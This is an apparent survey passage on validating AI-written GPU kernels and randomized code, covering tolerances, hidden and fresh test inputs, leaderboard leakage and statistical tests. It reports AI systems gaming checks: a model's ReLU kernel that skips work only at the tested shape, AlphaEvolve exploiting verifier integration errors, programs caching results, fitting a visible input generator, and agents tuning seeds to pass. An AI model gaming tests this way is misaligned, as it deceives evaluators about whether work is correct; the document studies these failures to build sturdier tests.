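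error ≤ (bf16 roundoff) × |result| + n × (fp32 roundoff) × (total size of the products)

This is approximate and assumes that the contract requires the candidate to add in fp32. Demmel and colleagues leave grading such mixed-precision code to future work.

### Tolerances set by measurement

For most operations nobody has derived a bound, so a tester can measure the rounding error of trusted code instead. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, take the measurement from the reference implementation itself, separately for each test input:

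1. Run the reference in fp32 and again in fp64, with the same weights and the same input. Call the results r³² and r⁶⁴, and let d be the absolute difference between them at each position.
2. For each output array, take the 99th percentile of d. Also take the 99th percentile of the relative difference, d / max(|r⁶⁴|, 10⁻¹²).
3. Multiply both percentiles by 4.
4. Raise the absolute figure to 10⁻⁸ if it is lower, and the relative figure to 10⁻⁵ if it is lower. These floors become the smallest tolerances that the oracle uses.
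5. If the relative figure exceeds 10⁻³, the ceiling, give no verdict.
6. Otherwise use the two figures as atol and rtol, and compare the candidate with r³² at every position.

The gap between the fp32 and fp64 runs is a proxy for the problem's conditioning. If an input makes large terms cancel, the fp32 run diverges from the fp64 run and the tolerance widens automatically. Without the ceiling, a severely ill-conditioned input would produce a tolerance wide enough to accept almost any output. Li and colleagues treat the reference as unusable for judging the candidate on such an input. They describe the settings as an empirical policy with no statistical guarantee, and note that the fp64 result may itself be slightly wrong.

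On the softmax problem, this procedure rejects an all-zero output whenever it returns a verdict. The largest correct output is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so any relative error under the ceiling corresponds to an absolute error far below 10⁻⁸. The absolute floor therefore sets the tolerance, and the largest error in an all-zero output is more than a hundred times that floor.

An alternative is to fix one tolerance for each operation and format. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) compares each candidate with an fp64 calculation, using an absolute tolerance and no relative term. Sarkar first chose these tolerances by hand, then set them from data in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026). For each operation and format, the later procedure runs a correct kernel on many inputs, records the largest error on each input that passes, and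 sets the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

| Operation and format | Tolerance chosen by hand | Calibrated tolerance | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, fp16 | 5 × 10⁻² | 2.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,184 |
| Softmax, fp16 | 2 × 10⁻² | 2.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 874 |
| Matrix product, fp32 | 5 × 10⁻² | 9.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 55 |
| Layer normalization, fp32 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 |

Sarkar tried the new tolerances on seven kernels with planted bugs. The share of test cases that exposed a bug rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. Most of the largest gains came from softmax kernels that mishandled the end of a row. For several other bugs, the tighter tolerance changed little or nothing because the old one already caught them on almost every input.

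Sarkar's calibration raised the number of false rejects from 0 to 20 in 1,882 cases with correct kernels. That is about 1%, but a validator usually fails a kernel after a single bad case. At this rate, a correct kernel tested on 100 independent cases would fail about two times in three. The 20 failures were concentrated in a few operations, so some kernels would fail much more often and others would always pass. Sarkar also calibrated and evaluated on the same runs, all from one model of GPU, so the error rates on new data could be higher.

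Applied to KernelBench's softmax problem, the oracles compare as follows. The chunked kernel is the one whose rows sum to 384.

| Oracle | Tolerance at a typical entry | Array of zeros | Chunked kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, bf16 | 10⁻² | passes | passes |
| KernelBench, fp32 | 10⁻⁴ | passes | fails |
| Sarkar's calibrated tolerance, fp16 | 2.29 × 10⁻⁵ | passes | fails |
| KernelAudit, fp32 | about 10⁻⁸ | fails | fails |

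Sarkar's tolerance is almost nine hundred times tighter than the hand-picked one but still accepts zeros, because it does not scale with the output. The average output of a softmax is one divided by the row length, so for rows longer than about 44,000 it falls below the tolerance of 2.29 × 10⁻⁵. Matrix products can have the opposite problem. Their outputs and rounding errors grow with the matrices, so a tolerance measured on small matrices may reject correct code on large ones. Sarkar lists the lack of a relative term as a limitation and expects that adding one would help with matrix products.

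Li and colleagues' procedure adapts to each input but fails in other ways. Suppose 2% of an output's entries are close to a million and the rest are around 0.05. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so rounding alone puts the 99th percentile of the absolute difference at about 0.016. The tolerance is four times that, roughly 0.06, so a candidate can return 0 for the other 98% of the output and still pass. The ceiling does not prevent this, because the relative differences are tiny throughout. It can also block a verdict on a good task if more than 1% of the correct outputs are so close to zero that their relative errors are large. Comparing each entry with the size of the terms that produced it, as grade A does, would fix both problems, but only for operations that someone has analysed.

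Sarkar's procedure requires a trusted kernel for every operation, and a new operation may not have one. Li and colleagues' procedure requires only a reference that runs in fp64, but it adds a slow run for each input.

### Lower precision as a cheat and as ordinary practice

Lin and colleagues rejected 6.4% of submissions for lowering the precision, but elsewhere engineers do this deliberately and publish the method. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) describes a program that computes every output in low precision, then uses a tolerance to decide which ones to recompute in high precision. This saves time when the share of outputs recomputed is smaller than the fraction of time that low precision saves. If low precision takes half as long, the program must recompute fewer than half of the outputs.

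According to Demmel and colleagues, NVIDIA's cuBLAS can emulate fp64 matrix multiplication on low-precision hardware. It first checks the matrices quickly to see whether the result will meet the grade A bound, and uses ordinary fp64 if it cannot guarantee that.

Whether low precision is a cheat therefore depends on whether the task specifies a method or an accuracy. If it specifies a method, a validator has to read or trace the code, and it will reject cuBLAS's approach along with the dishonest ones. If it specifies an accuracy, the validator only needs to check the output. Li and colleagues judge kernels by accuracy. In their audit, they note conversions to low precision in the source code but never fail a kernel for them.

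A contract that fixes the accuracy seems better for most purposes, provided that the tolerance fits the promised format. Li and colleagues' relative floor of 10⁻⁵ is about 170 times the roundoff of fp32 but only a fiftieth of the roundoff of fp16, so an operation on individual numbers that secretly runs in fp16 would usually fail even without a rule about formats. Ill-conditioning does not help such code much, since it magnifies both the candidate's error and the measured error of the fp32 reference. KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance of 10⁻² is more than twice the roundoff of bf16 and about twenty times that of fp16, and its absolute part can be far larger than the output.

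An accuracy contract holds only for the inputs tested. The Ozaki programs earned an A when the matrix entries were similar in size, but lost it when the sizes ranged from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. A test on well-behaved random matrices would not reveal this difference, which a user who chose fp64 for its range would notice.

### Exact checks and the exploits that led to them

The verifier's own arithmetic can also let wrong outputs through. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, and the programs are kept or discarded based on an evaluator's scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object with some extreme property. They report that it exploited loopholes in their verifiers, especially where the verifier checked a condition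 at a finite set of points instead of everywhere.

The first problem the researchers gave AlphaEvolve concerned functions that overlap strongly with shifted copies of themselves. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at certain points and assumes how it behaves between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the integration to get an impossibly high score. In hindsight, the researchers would have allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the verifier would not have missed anything between sample points.

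Another problem asked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. If the verifier accepts nearly equal distances, an optimizer can use the same exploit as in the softmax problem and shrink part of the figure until all the differences fall below the tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by scaling every polygon to the same diameter and dividing its error by the square of its shortest side length. AlphaEvolve then found polygons with three equidistant vertices, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

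Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. For a problem about points lying on lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the program could decide each case without rounding. This restriction excludes some valid arrangements.

When a verifier can't compute exact values, it can round in the direction that makes the candidate harder to accept. Interval arithmetic does this systematically by storing a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounding them outwards, so the true value always lies between them. The verifier accepts only if the whole interval satisfies the condition. Georgiev and colleagues followed the same principle when they searched for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. They counted only the parts of the solid that provably stayed inside the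 corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84.

That caution matters most when the improvement is small. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent that describes how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The bound fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a change of less than 0.0002. One quantity in the calculation has no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound, which can only make the final result worse. A rigorous certificate then ruled out a numerical artefact as the source of the gain.

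GPU kernels do not benefit as easily from exact arithmetic. Rounding occurs only in the verifier when it checks a polygon for the required property, but a kernel also rounds its own results. Even with an exact reference, the test still needs a tolerance for the kernel's error.

For matrix products, a tester can avoid setting a tolerance by choosing inputs that need no rounding. If both matrices contain only whole numbers from −8 to 8, each product is at most 64 in magnitude, and a sum of 4,096 of them is at most 262,144. fp32 can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so an fp32 kernel makes no rounding error in any order of addition. The oracle can then check for exact equality, and a single skipped nonzero term causes a failure. But fp16 also represents these small inputs exactly, so the test cannot detect a kernel that multiplies in fp16 and adds in fp32. The method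 also doesn't work for softmax, because the exponential of a nonzero whole number is irrational and every program has to round it.

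## Choosing and hiding the test inputs

A tolerance limits a candidate's error only on the inputs the tester tries, so the candidate can return anything on other inputs. To test a GPU kernel, the tester separately chooses the values, shapes, and number type (such as fp32 or fp16) of the input arrays. KernelBench fixes the shape and type for each task and draws all five of its random inputs from a single distribution.

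### A ReLU kernel that returns its input

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tests ReLU kernels on a 4,096 by 393,216 array of random numbers from 0 to 1. None of them is negative, so a kernel that just returns its input passes even with a tolerance of zero.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given a prompt that included the code for generating the test inputs, wrote a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged if the array is 4,096 by 393,216. For any other shape, the kernel computes ReLU. It scored 374 times PyTorch's speed, the highest speedup in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, which is plausible because an accidental bug would be unlikely to include a working fallback for every other shape.

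Their own validator runs each kernel on four versions of the inputs, and the kernel must pass on all of them:

| Change to the inputs | Faults it targets |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary errors |
| Multiply by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that build up in long sums |
| Multiply by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by a tiny variance |
| Multiply by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

Negation caught the most failures, while the two scalings mostly caught unintentional numerical mistakes. For example, one kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that can subtract two nearly equal numbers. Its error was below 10⁻⁴ on the ordinary inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

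Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with five attempts per task. On 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6%), at least one model produced a kernel that passed the ordinary test but failed a hidden one. The same happened on six more tasks where a faster PyTorch baseline also changed the result substantially. Of the 29 tasks, 26 were single operations such as ReLU. A task counts if any model produced even one bad kernel, so the share of bad kernels is probably much lower than 11.6%. The 11.6% also includes both shortcuts and honest mistakes.

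### Wrong kernels that survived

After these tests, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the source code of each one, and both models flagged the same six. On review, two of the six had only fixed a loop length to the size stated in the task, which is normal practice. The researchers classed the other four as genuine hacks:

- Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for a hinge loss, which averages over 32,768 × 32,768 predictions and compares each one with a target of +1 or −1. The kernel looked up the target by row when it should have used the column.
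- GPT-5.5 computed running products along each row and stopped once a product had shrunk to exactly zero, leaving zeros in the rest of the row.
- Gemini 3 Flash replaced the length of a vector with a constant. The constant is right unless one of 32 clusters is empty, which never happened with random inputs.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros where the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the difference was smaller than the tolerance.

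The hinge-loss kernel shows a limitation that the four transformations share. When the predictions are independent random numbers, the correct and incorrect averages differ by only about 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the inputs by a constant keeps rows and columns interchangeable, so the kernel passes every time. Structured inputs would expose the error. For example, if the predictions are 1 in the first half of the rows and 0 in the second, and the targets are +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, the correct loss is 1 but the kernel returns 0.5.

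The count of four could include one kernel that it shouldn't and miss others that it should include. The running-product kernel is correct, up to rounding, for any finite inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays at zero. Only its speed depends on the test values. One of the two models also flagged eight further kernels that the other passed. Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance, which would make them false accepts too.

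### Shapes that leave a remainder

A kernel usually processes a row in blocks of a fixed size, often a power of two. When the row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to put something in the empty places. For softmax the filler should be −∞, because its exponential is 0. One of the faulty kernels that Sarkar tested uses 0, whose exponential is 1, so each empty place adds 1 to the denominator. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct outputs are all 1/3, but this kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 leaves no empty places, so the error disappears.

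To find such bugs, Sarkar used a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically. Each operation has a schema that lists its dimensions and which of them must match. For a matrix product, the fuzzer picks sizes M, K and N and builds one M × K matrix and one K × N matrix. The available sizes deliberately include awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025, as well as 256. The fuzzer also switches between fp32 and fp16.

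This method caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The softmax kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen inputs. It failed on none of 10 when Sarkar allowed only regular sizes, and on 6 of 10 when Sarkar allowed only boundary sizes. The input's values matter as well as its shape. If a row contains a 9, the total is at least e⁹, or about 8,100, and an extra 1 hardly changes it.

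Sarkar planted the nine bugs, copying mistakes that language models are known to make. None was a shortcut designed to pass the test. The perfect score therefore shows that the method finds familiar kinds of bugs, but not how often models write them or how many other bugs the method would miss.

A follow-up by Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, with eight runs per kernel. Five of them were:

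| Inputs | Runs in which a faulty kernel failed | Runs in which a correct kernel failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (such as 128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (such as 1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, with 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with extreme values | 99% | 94% |

NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. Sarkar's oracle failed any output that contained a NaN, even when the reference returned one too, which caused the false rejects in the last two rows. The 99% is also nearly worthless, because a test that fails 94% of correct runs would fail most faulty ones for the same reason. Sarkar proposes accepting a NaN wherever the reference has one. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping any test on which the reference gives no finite answer, which removed only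 two of 1,000 tests.

Boundary sizes can also hide bugs. An attention kernel should divide its scores by √D, where D is one of the dimensions. A planted bug omitted this division, which makes no difference when D is 1. Boundary sizes exposed the bug in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes, so a tester needs both small and ordinary shapes.

The number type made little difference in this study. Tests in fp32 alone and in fp16 alone each caught 74% of the planted bugs, probably because most of those bugs, such as a missing factor of 0.5, give wrong results in any format. But a pass in one format is weak evidence about another. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger effect when they asked the models for new kernels in bf16. On tasks that chain several operations, GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% in fp32 but only 84.5% in bf16, even though the bf16 tolerance was ten times looser.

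### New values at the original shape

Neither set of tests would catch both the ReLU kernel and the softmax kernel. The table assumes that the original softmax rows fill their blocks exactly, as KernelBench's rows of 393,216 elements do with blocks of 1,024 elements, and that rows in some of the new shapes do not.

| Test inputs | ReLU kernel with a shape check | Softmax kernel with the wrong filler |
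|---|---|---|
| Original shape, values from 0 to 1 | passes | passes |
| Original shape, negative values | fails | passes |
| New shapes, values from 0 to 1 | passes | fails |
| New shapes, negative values | passes | fails |

A tester who varies shapes and values together can still miss the ReLU kernel's shortcut, because it runs only at the original shape. At least some tests need to use new values at the shape the agent knew about.

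Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed. They argue that fitting a kernel to one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast, and give the example of a kernel whose loop length was fixed at 64. The compiler could write out all 64 steps in advance, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Their argument is fair when the task specifies the shape. Even the softmax kernel is correct if the task asks only for rows of 256. But a kernel meant for a general library has to handle every shape the library accepts, so its tester cannot skip shape tests.

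### Tasks whose correct output barely changes

Drawing more random values doesn't help when almost none of them expose the bug. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, describe a KernelBench task that ends by summing 64 numbers, applying the GELU function, and adding a constant called the bias. One AI-written kernel stops its loop a step early and sums only 32 of the 64. With KernelBench's inputs, both sums are well below zero, where GELU returns almost exactly 0. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the right and wrong answers never differed by more than 5 × 10⁻⁴, well within the tolerance of 10⁻². A kernel that computed nothing and returned only the bias would also pass.

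That kernel came from a public collection of 6,988 that had all passed KernelBench's test. Biberstein and colleagues analysed the code instead of sampling inputs and found 226 kernels (3.2%) that compute the wrong result, confirming each with a specific input. Another 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by reading shared memory while other threads might still be writing to it.

A tester can look for such tasks before any agent sees them. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, screened 200 KernelBench tasks while building their own benchmark, robust-kbench. They removed a task if it met any of these conditions:

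- All outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01.
- The outputs had a standard deviation below 0.01 across random seeds.
- The outputs were nearly uniform along a whole axis of the array.
- Changing the random inputs changed the outputs by less than 0.01.
- The PyTorch reference did needless work, in the judgement of a language model.

Their list includes the GELU task, softmax and the Frobenius norm, and an array of zeros passes the last two. The kernels from their evolutionary search had an average speedup of 3.13x on all 200 tasks and 1.49x after the contaminated tasks were removed.

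Cheating does not explain the whole drop. About 60 of the 88 listed tasks are there only because the reference is inefficient. In one, PyTorch multiplies by a diagonal matrix stored in full. A kernel that scales each row instead gives the right answer 51 times as fast. This kernel is correct, though its speedup is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every possible input. One of them takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 detected the constant outputs and returned zeros for all three tasks, with speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. No test input can reject this answer, because it is correct. The fault lies in the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues dropped all three.

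To find these tasks, they ran each reference with three random seeds under each of the four transformations and looked for outputs that never changed from seed to seed. Checking only the ordinary inputs gave false alarms, mostly from deep networks whose untrained outputs were almost constant. Those outputs changed once the inputs were rescaled or negated.

A flawed benchmark task can sometimes be repaired instead of removed. In response to METR, an AI evaluation group whose filters had removed 43 tasks, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* repaired tasks where possible and replaced them only when they couldn't be repaired. For instance, some tasks applied a softmax after reducing each row to one number, so its output was always 1. The update moved these steps into a meaningful order. It also added a function that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed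 ones, which is off by default.

### How hidden inputs wear out

An agent that does not know the test inputs cannot tailor its code to them, but this protection weakens with use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four transformations, which are fixed and now public. They also warn that an agent told which hidden test it failed could patch that case without fixing the underlying bug.

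Even a bare score leaks information if the agent can ask for it often enough. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how much for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit yes-or-no labels for a test set and see what share they got right. Their attack needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k sets of random labels.
2. Keep the sets that score better than half.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept sets chose.

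Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the score rises above one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n), as long as k is small compared with n. With 4,000 labels, guessing scores about 57% after 400 submissions and about 71% after 4,000, but the final entry is still right only half the time on new data.

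Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. Under the same kind of attack, the false gain then grows only as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition with an ordinary leaderboard, so the worst case may be rare among human entrants.

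Kernel tests return a pass or fail, which reveals less than a precise score, but four fixed transformations are much easier to learn than 4,000 labels. If the hidden tests determine the reward in reinforcement learning, training has to use their results, so it can favour code that fits the hidden inputs even though the model never sees them.

### Fresh inputs, less feedback and blind prompts

Drawing new inputs for every submission prevents an agent from fitting particular examples. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) use two secret seeds in *HPCAgent-Bench*. One generates the inputs for the scores an agent sees while working, and the other generates the inputs for the final grade. The inputs vary in size as well as in value. When they used fixed inputs instead, one program saved its earlier result and returned it whenever it recognised the input, for a speedup of 5,309. On fresh inputs,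 its speedup was 20. Lin and colleagues also move the data to a different memory address before each timed run, so that a program cannot recognise a repeated input by its location.

An agent can fit its code to the input generator, even if each test draws fresh inputs. In one of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks, the program had to find the first match in an array. The agents could read an input generator that always placed the only match within a certain window, although the task did not require this. Twelve final answers searched that window first, which gave correct results on every input that generator could produce but wrong results whenever a match came earlier. The benchmark caught them because its real generator, which the agents could not read, put an earlier match in every array.

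If the validator draws fresh inputs for each submission, a wrong program can eventually pass by being resubmitted unchanged. Suppose a kernel fails on 13 of every 30 inputs, like Sarkar's softmax kernel, and the validator draws five independent inputs per submission. The kernel passes about 6% of the time, so it has a 91% chance of passing at least once in 40 submissions. With 30 inputs per submission, each submission's chance of passing falls to about one in 25 million. A fixed hidden set doesn't have this problem, because a deterministic program that fails on it once will always fail. A validator can use both fixed hidden inputs and fresh ones.

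Limiting feedback stops the leak more directly, but it can lead agents to produce slower code. When Budanaz and colleagues gave agents no scores and only one submission, the resulting programs ran at 0.88 times the speed of those from agents with unlimited scores and submissions. They recommend allowing unlimited scores but only one final submission, which did not measurably slow the programs. One agent tried to infer hidden properties of the test inputs from its scores, but gained nothing because the final grade used the other seed.

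*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split for whole scientific programs. Agents can run a public test, typically on two inputs, as often as they like. A private verifier then checks the final version on about four inputs, which are often larger than the public ones or newly generated. In 14 trials on two of the 32 tasks, the verifier accepted all six valid programs and rejected all eight that the researchers had made invalid. As with Sarkar's bugs, the researchers chose the faults themselves. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, also separates public from hidden cases but makes refreshing the inputs optional.

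The last option is to leave the test inputs out of the prompt. For the four tasks with surviving hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and the exact sizes, and described only what each dimension meant. None of the newly generated kernels repeated the hack. This is weak evidence, because new attempts with the original prompt might also have avoided the hack, and they report no such comparison. KernelBench is also public, so a model may know its inputs from training data. Hiding exact sizes also puts legitimate kernels at a disadvantage, because models use those sizes to write fast code.

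Someone training a model on kernel tasks could show the model the exact input shapes, draw new values for each reward, and keep a second input generator for a final check. The second generator should produce different kinds of inputs, such as structured arrays and awkward sizes, where the contract allows them. It remains useful only as long as its results never influence training or the choice between candidates.

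## Statistical tests: error rates, sample sizes and assertion bounds

Besides choosing good hidden inputs, the tester of a randomized program has to run it many times on each input and decide whether the results could plausibly have come from correct code. A hypothesis test makes that decision by a fixed rule. The claim being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that the outputs follow the specified distribution. The test calculates a statistic from the outputs, such as their average, and rejects the program if the statistic is too extreme. The tester sets the cutoff by choosing the significance level, which is the probability of rejecting a correct program. The power, or probability of rejecting a faulty program, depends on the fault.

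### A coin that lands heads 51% of the time

Suppose a program should simulate a fair coin, but a faulty version returns heads with probability 0.51. The statistic is the share of heads in n flips, which for a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A significance level of 0.001, split between too many heads and too few, puts the cutoffs 3.29 standard deviations from 0.5. For a power of 0.9, the faulty coin's average of 0.51 must lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond the upper cutoff. So

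0.01 = (3.29 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

which gives n of about 52,000. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of flips. At the same significance level, other sample sizes give:

| Flips | Chance of rejecting the 0.51 coin | Smallest heads probability above 0.5 that the test rejects 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.572 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.523 |
| 52,000 | 90% | 0.510 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.502 |

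With 1,000 flips, the test accepts anything from 448 to 552 heads. A fair coin passes 99.9% of the time and the faulty one 99.6%, so a pass is almost no evidence of which coin the program simulates. With 52,000 flips, a fair coin is ten times as likely to pass as the faulty one. A pass is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the faults in question would have made the test fail.

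A test's power is the probability that a wrong program fails it, which is different from the probability that a passing program is correct. In *ProbTest*, Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025) calculate how many times to run a test that checks a yes-or-no condition on each output. If a program violates the condition in 1% of runs, 390 runs will show at least one violation with probability 0.98. This is the test's power, but they conclude that when all 390 runs pass, the condition holds with probability 0.98. If only 0.1% of candidates are correct, as on the hard task described earlier, and every wrong one violates the condition in 1% of runs, a passing program is correct about 5% of the time. A program that violates the condition in only 0.1% of runs passes all 390 with probability 0.68.

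Their rule also rejects a program after a single violation. That suits a condition that must always hold, such as a list staying in order. In one set of trials, the method found each of eight planted bugs in a randomized list structure at least 95% of the time. But the rule is too strict for a requirement that allows violations in up to 1% of runs. A program with violations in 0.5% of runs meets that requirement but would fail the 390-run test 86% of the time.

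### Retrying until the test passes

All these error rates assume that the test runs once. Resubmitting an unchanged program defeats them, just as it defeats freshly drawn inputs. If a wrong program passes 5% of runs, its chance of passing at least one of 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A faulty program can pass through repeated test runs without the agent intending it, because many build systems automatically re-run a failed test in case the failure was a fluke. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline that retries until something passes, without recording the attempts, fills its accepted code with programs that passed by luck. It recommends recording every attempt. A retry is legitimate when the record shows that the program and the test stayed the same and the surrounding system had failed, for example through a timeout.

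Generating a new program for each attempt has a similar drawback. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulated repeated attempts at coding problems, with a penalty for wrong code that passed. The benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could turn negative, because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries and code that passed on the remaining, harder problems was more likely to be wrong.

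### Searching for a lucky seed

An agent that sets the random seed in its own code can retry before it submits. It can try 20 seeds and submit the program with a passing seed fixed. The chance that at least one seed passes is again 0.64, but the tester sees only one submission. Re-running the program does not reveal the retries, because the fixed seed produces the same output every time. Dutta and colleagues built FLASH, a tool that helps developers find flaky tests by running a test under many seeds and reporting the seeds that make it fail. The same search can just as easily find seeds that make a test pass.

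Agents already tune the random seed. The last improvement that one automated research agent kept was changing the seed from 42 to 137, as a commenter pointed out in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure.

Selection can favour lucky seeds even when the agent has no control over them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two methods of searching for reward functions to train reinforcement-learning agents. One was random search. The other, CMA-ES, concentrates its search around the candidates that have scored best so far. Each candidate was trained and scored on three seeds per task, and the best three from each method were scored again on ten fresh seeds:

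| | Best score on three seeds | Best score among the finalists on ten fresh seeds | Change for each finalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.596 | −0.120, −0.096, −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022, +0.042, +0.108 |

The method that had looked better scored worse than the other on the fresh seeds. Selection on lucky scores would explain why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell but not why the other finalists' scores rose, so the fresh seeds may also have differed in difficulty. Three finalists per method are too few to treat this comparison as more than an illustration.

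### One counted run, or a stricter test

The simplest remedy is to count only one run and draw its seed after the agent has submitted its code. The agent can still test privately with other seeds, but it can't predict the counted run's random numbers. This works only if the submitted code takes its randomness from the validator. To detect a seed hidden in the code, the validator can run the code with two seeds and check that the outputs differ.

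*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which an agent runs its own experiments. The system first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It credits the agent's best result only if the improvement clearly exceeds that variation on new seeds.

If the agent needs several submissions, the tester can make each test stricter. To keep the chance that a wrong program ever passes below 5% over 20 tries, it must pass each try at most 0.25% of the time. For the 0.51 coin, at the same significance level, that takes surprisingly few extra flips:

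| Submissions allowed | Flips per submission |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61,000 |
| 20 | 93,000 |
| 1,000 | 129,000 |

The protection covers only the fault the tester planned for. A coin with a 0.505 probability of heads passes a single 93,000-flip test about 60% of the time, so it will almost certainly pass at least once in 20 submissions.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard correction for multiple tests, limits how often a correct program fails at least one of several tests. If a validator runs 50 independent tests, each at a significance level of 0.001, a correct program fails at least one about 5% of the time. Dividing the significance level by 50 lowers this rate to about 0.1%. But this also makes each test harder to fail, so applying the correction to an agent's repeated submissions would let more wrong programs through.

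A sequential test decides after each output whether to stop. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester tracks how much more likely the flips so far would be from the 0.51 coin than from a fair one. Each head multiplies this ratio by 1.02 and each tail multiplies it by 0.98. The test rejects the program once the ratio reaches 900 and accepts it once the ratio falls to about 0.1. These limits give a significance level of 0.001 and a power of 0.9. On average, the test needs about 11,500 flips for a fair coin and about 29,500 for the faulty one. A fixed-size test that checks only for too many heads needs 47,800.

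*AgentAssay* (2026) uses a sequential test to check whether AI agents have become worse after a change. The test's limits already account for checking the result after every trial. An ordinary test's limits don't, so applying one after every batch and stopping at the first pass amounts to retrying. A new submission after a rejection also restarts the sequential test, so the tester still has to cap the number of submissions or correct for them.

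### Why developers choose loose bounds

Most tests of randomized code do not state a significance level. The developer picks the threshold, called the assertion bound, by intuition. A bound that is too tight makes the test flaky, while one that is too loose lets faulty code pass. Developers have to investigate the flaky failures but don't notice the missed faults, so they tend to choose loose bounds. The developers of deepchem, a chemistry library, told Xia, Dutta and colleagues (*FASER*) that they did so because spurious failures had wasted their small team's time.

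Xia and colleagues examined, among other tests, one from cleverhans, a library of attacks that alter a model's inputs to make it misclassify them. The test attacks 100 random points and requires that fewer than half keep their original label. In 100 runs of the correct code, the share that did never exceeded 0.24, so an attack could become much less effective and still pass. The researchers then changed one minus sign to a plus, which made the attack start from the wrong place, and the test did not detect the error.

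FASER chooses a new bound in five steps:

1. Remove any fixed seeds, run the test 100 times, and record the value that the assertion checks.
2. Make mutants, which are deliberately damaged copies of the code, by changing an operator or swapping similar library functions, for example one that fills an array with zeros for one that fills it with ones. Run each mutant 100 times too. Discard those that crash or whose values have much the same distribution as the original's.
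3. For each possible bound, estimate how often correct code would pass.
4. For each possible bound, calculate the mutation score, which is the average share of runs in which the test rejects a mutant.
5. Choose the bound that maximizes a weighted sum of these two figures, provided that correct code passes more than 99% of the time. Change the test only if the mutation score rises by more than five percentage points.

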